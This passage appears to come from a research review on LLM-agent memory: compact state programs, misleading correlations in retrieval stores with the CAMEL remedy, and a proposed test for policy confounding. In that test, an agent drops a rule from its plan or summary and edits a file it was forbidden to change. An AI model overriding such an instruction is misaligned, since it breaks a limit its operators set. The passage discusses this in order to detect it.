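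*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* replaces the agent's free-form summary with a short program. The program keeps a set of named fields, such as the agent's location and the places it has searched. At each step, it updates them from their old values, the last action and the newest observation. A language model proposes programs, and a search keeps those that shorten the text while preserving the agent's success. In household and science tasks, the best programs cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71%, with no systematic difference in success.

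A designer can read such a program and compare its fields with the list of variables the task requires. Hiding groups of fields from the agent significantly lowered success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 points, so the agent was using that information. However, the search used only 12 training tasks for each type of household task, so a field that matters only in rare situations could disappear without lowering success on those tasks.

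### Misleading correlations in stored trajectories

Some agents also keep a permanent store of past interactions and retrieve the entries that seem most relevant to a new task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines misleading correlations in such stores. In its example, a household agent has to heat something. This type of task causes the agent to retrieve old entries that mention a microwave, and also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. The agent may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved entry mentions one.

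The study looked for three sources of such correlations: a common cause that appears in the data, a common cause that doesn't, and selection in what gets stored. These are the results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on household tasks, without a store and with a store called A-Mem:

| | No store | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | 51.9% | 76.3% |
| Misled by a recorded common cause | 10.6% | 39.5% |
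| Misled by an unrecorded common cause | 7.3% | 61.8% |
| Misled by selection | 15.8% | 33.2% |

The store made the agent more capable and much easier to mislead. Some added risk is unavoidable, since an agent without a store can't retrieve a misleading entry. The study concludes that retrieving less would not remove the risk while keeping the benefit, because the same similarity search finds both useful and misleading entries.

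Its remedy, CAMEL, changes the vectors that the store uses to compare entries. It subtracts from each vector the average of all entries written in the same step, which removes the features that those entries share because of their common setting. During retrieval, CAMEL also favours entries whose relevance doesn't depend on these features. With another store, G-Memory, and a Llama 4 model, CAMEL reduced errors due to unrecorded causes on household tasks from 57.6% to 38.3%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%.

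The subtraction is meant to remove irrelevant shared features, but it may also remove important ones. If every entry from a step reflects a green signal, for example, the vectors may lose that information. The text of the entries would stay the same, but the agent would find it harder to retrieve them by that fact.

Stored trajectories resemble policy confounding more than planted labels do, because the agent's actions produce the next entries. A misleading entry can lead to an action, and the record of that action can later support the same mistake. But the study's main experiments used correlations from existing datasets and did not track this feedback loop as an agent filled its own store.

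### What a direct test would require

No published study appears to have tested a language-model agent for policy confounding, or to have tested the leading models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, for false groupings. The most capable models in the studies of summaries are older or smaller, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differed fivefold in how many rules they dropped, so results for one model may not carry over to another.

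A designer who trains an agent could run the test on saved copies of the model. The rule against changing a certain file would be a suitable variable, because the task requires it and the model's own plan can stand in for it. At each saved copy, the designer would:

1. Swap the instruction for one that permits the change, leave the plan as it is, and measure how much the probability of editing the file changes.
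2. Keep the instruction, remove the rule from the plan, and check whether the agent still obeys it.
3. Count how often the model's own training attempts contained a plan without the rule.

If early copies obey the instruction without help from the plan, later copies don't, and such plans become rare in training over the same period, that would be good evidence of policy confounding.

If an agent writes summaries of its history, the designer also needs to compare its summaries of two histories that are identical except that one includes a rule against editing a file. If the summary of that history omits the rule, the designer can add it by hand and let the agent continue. If the agent then follows the rule, the problem was that the summary had merged the two histories. If it still edits the file, the model is not following a rule in its context, and better summaries won't help.
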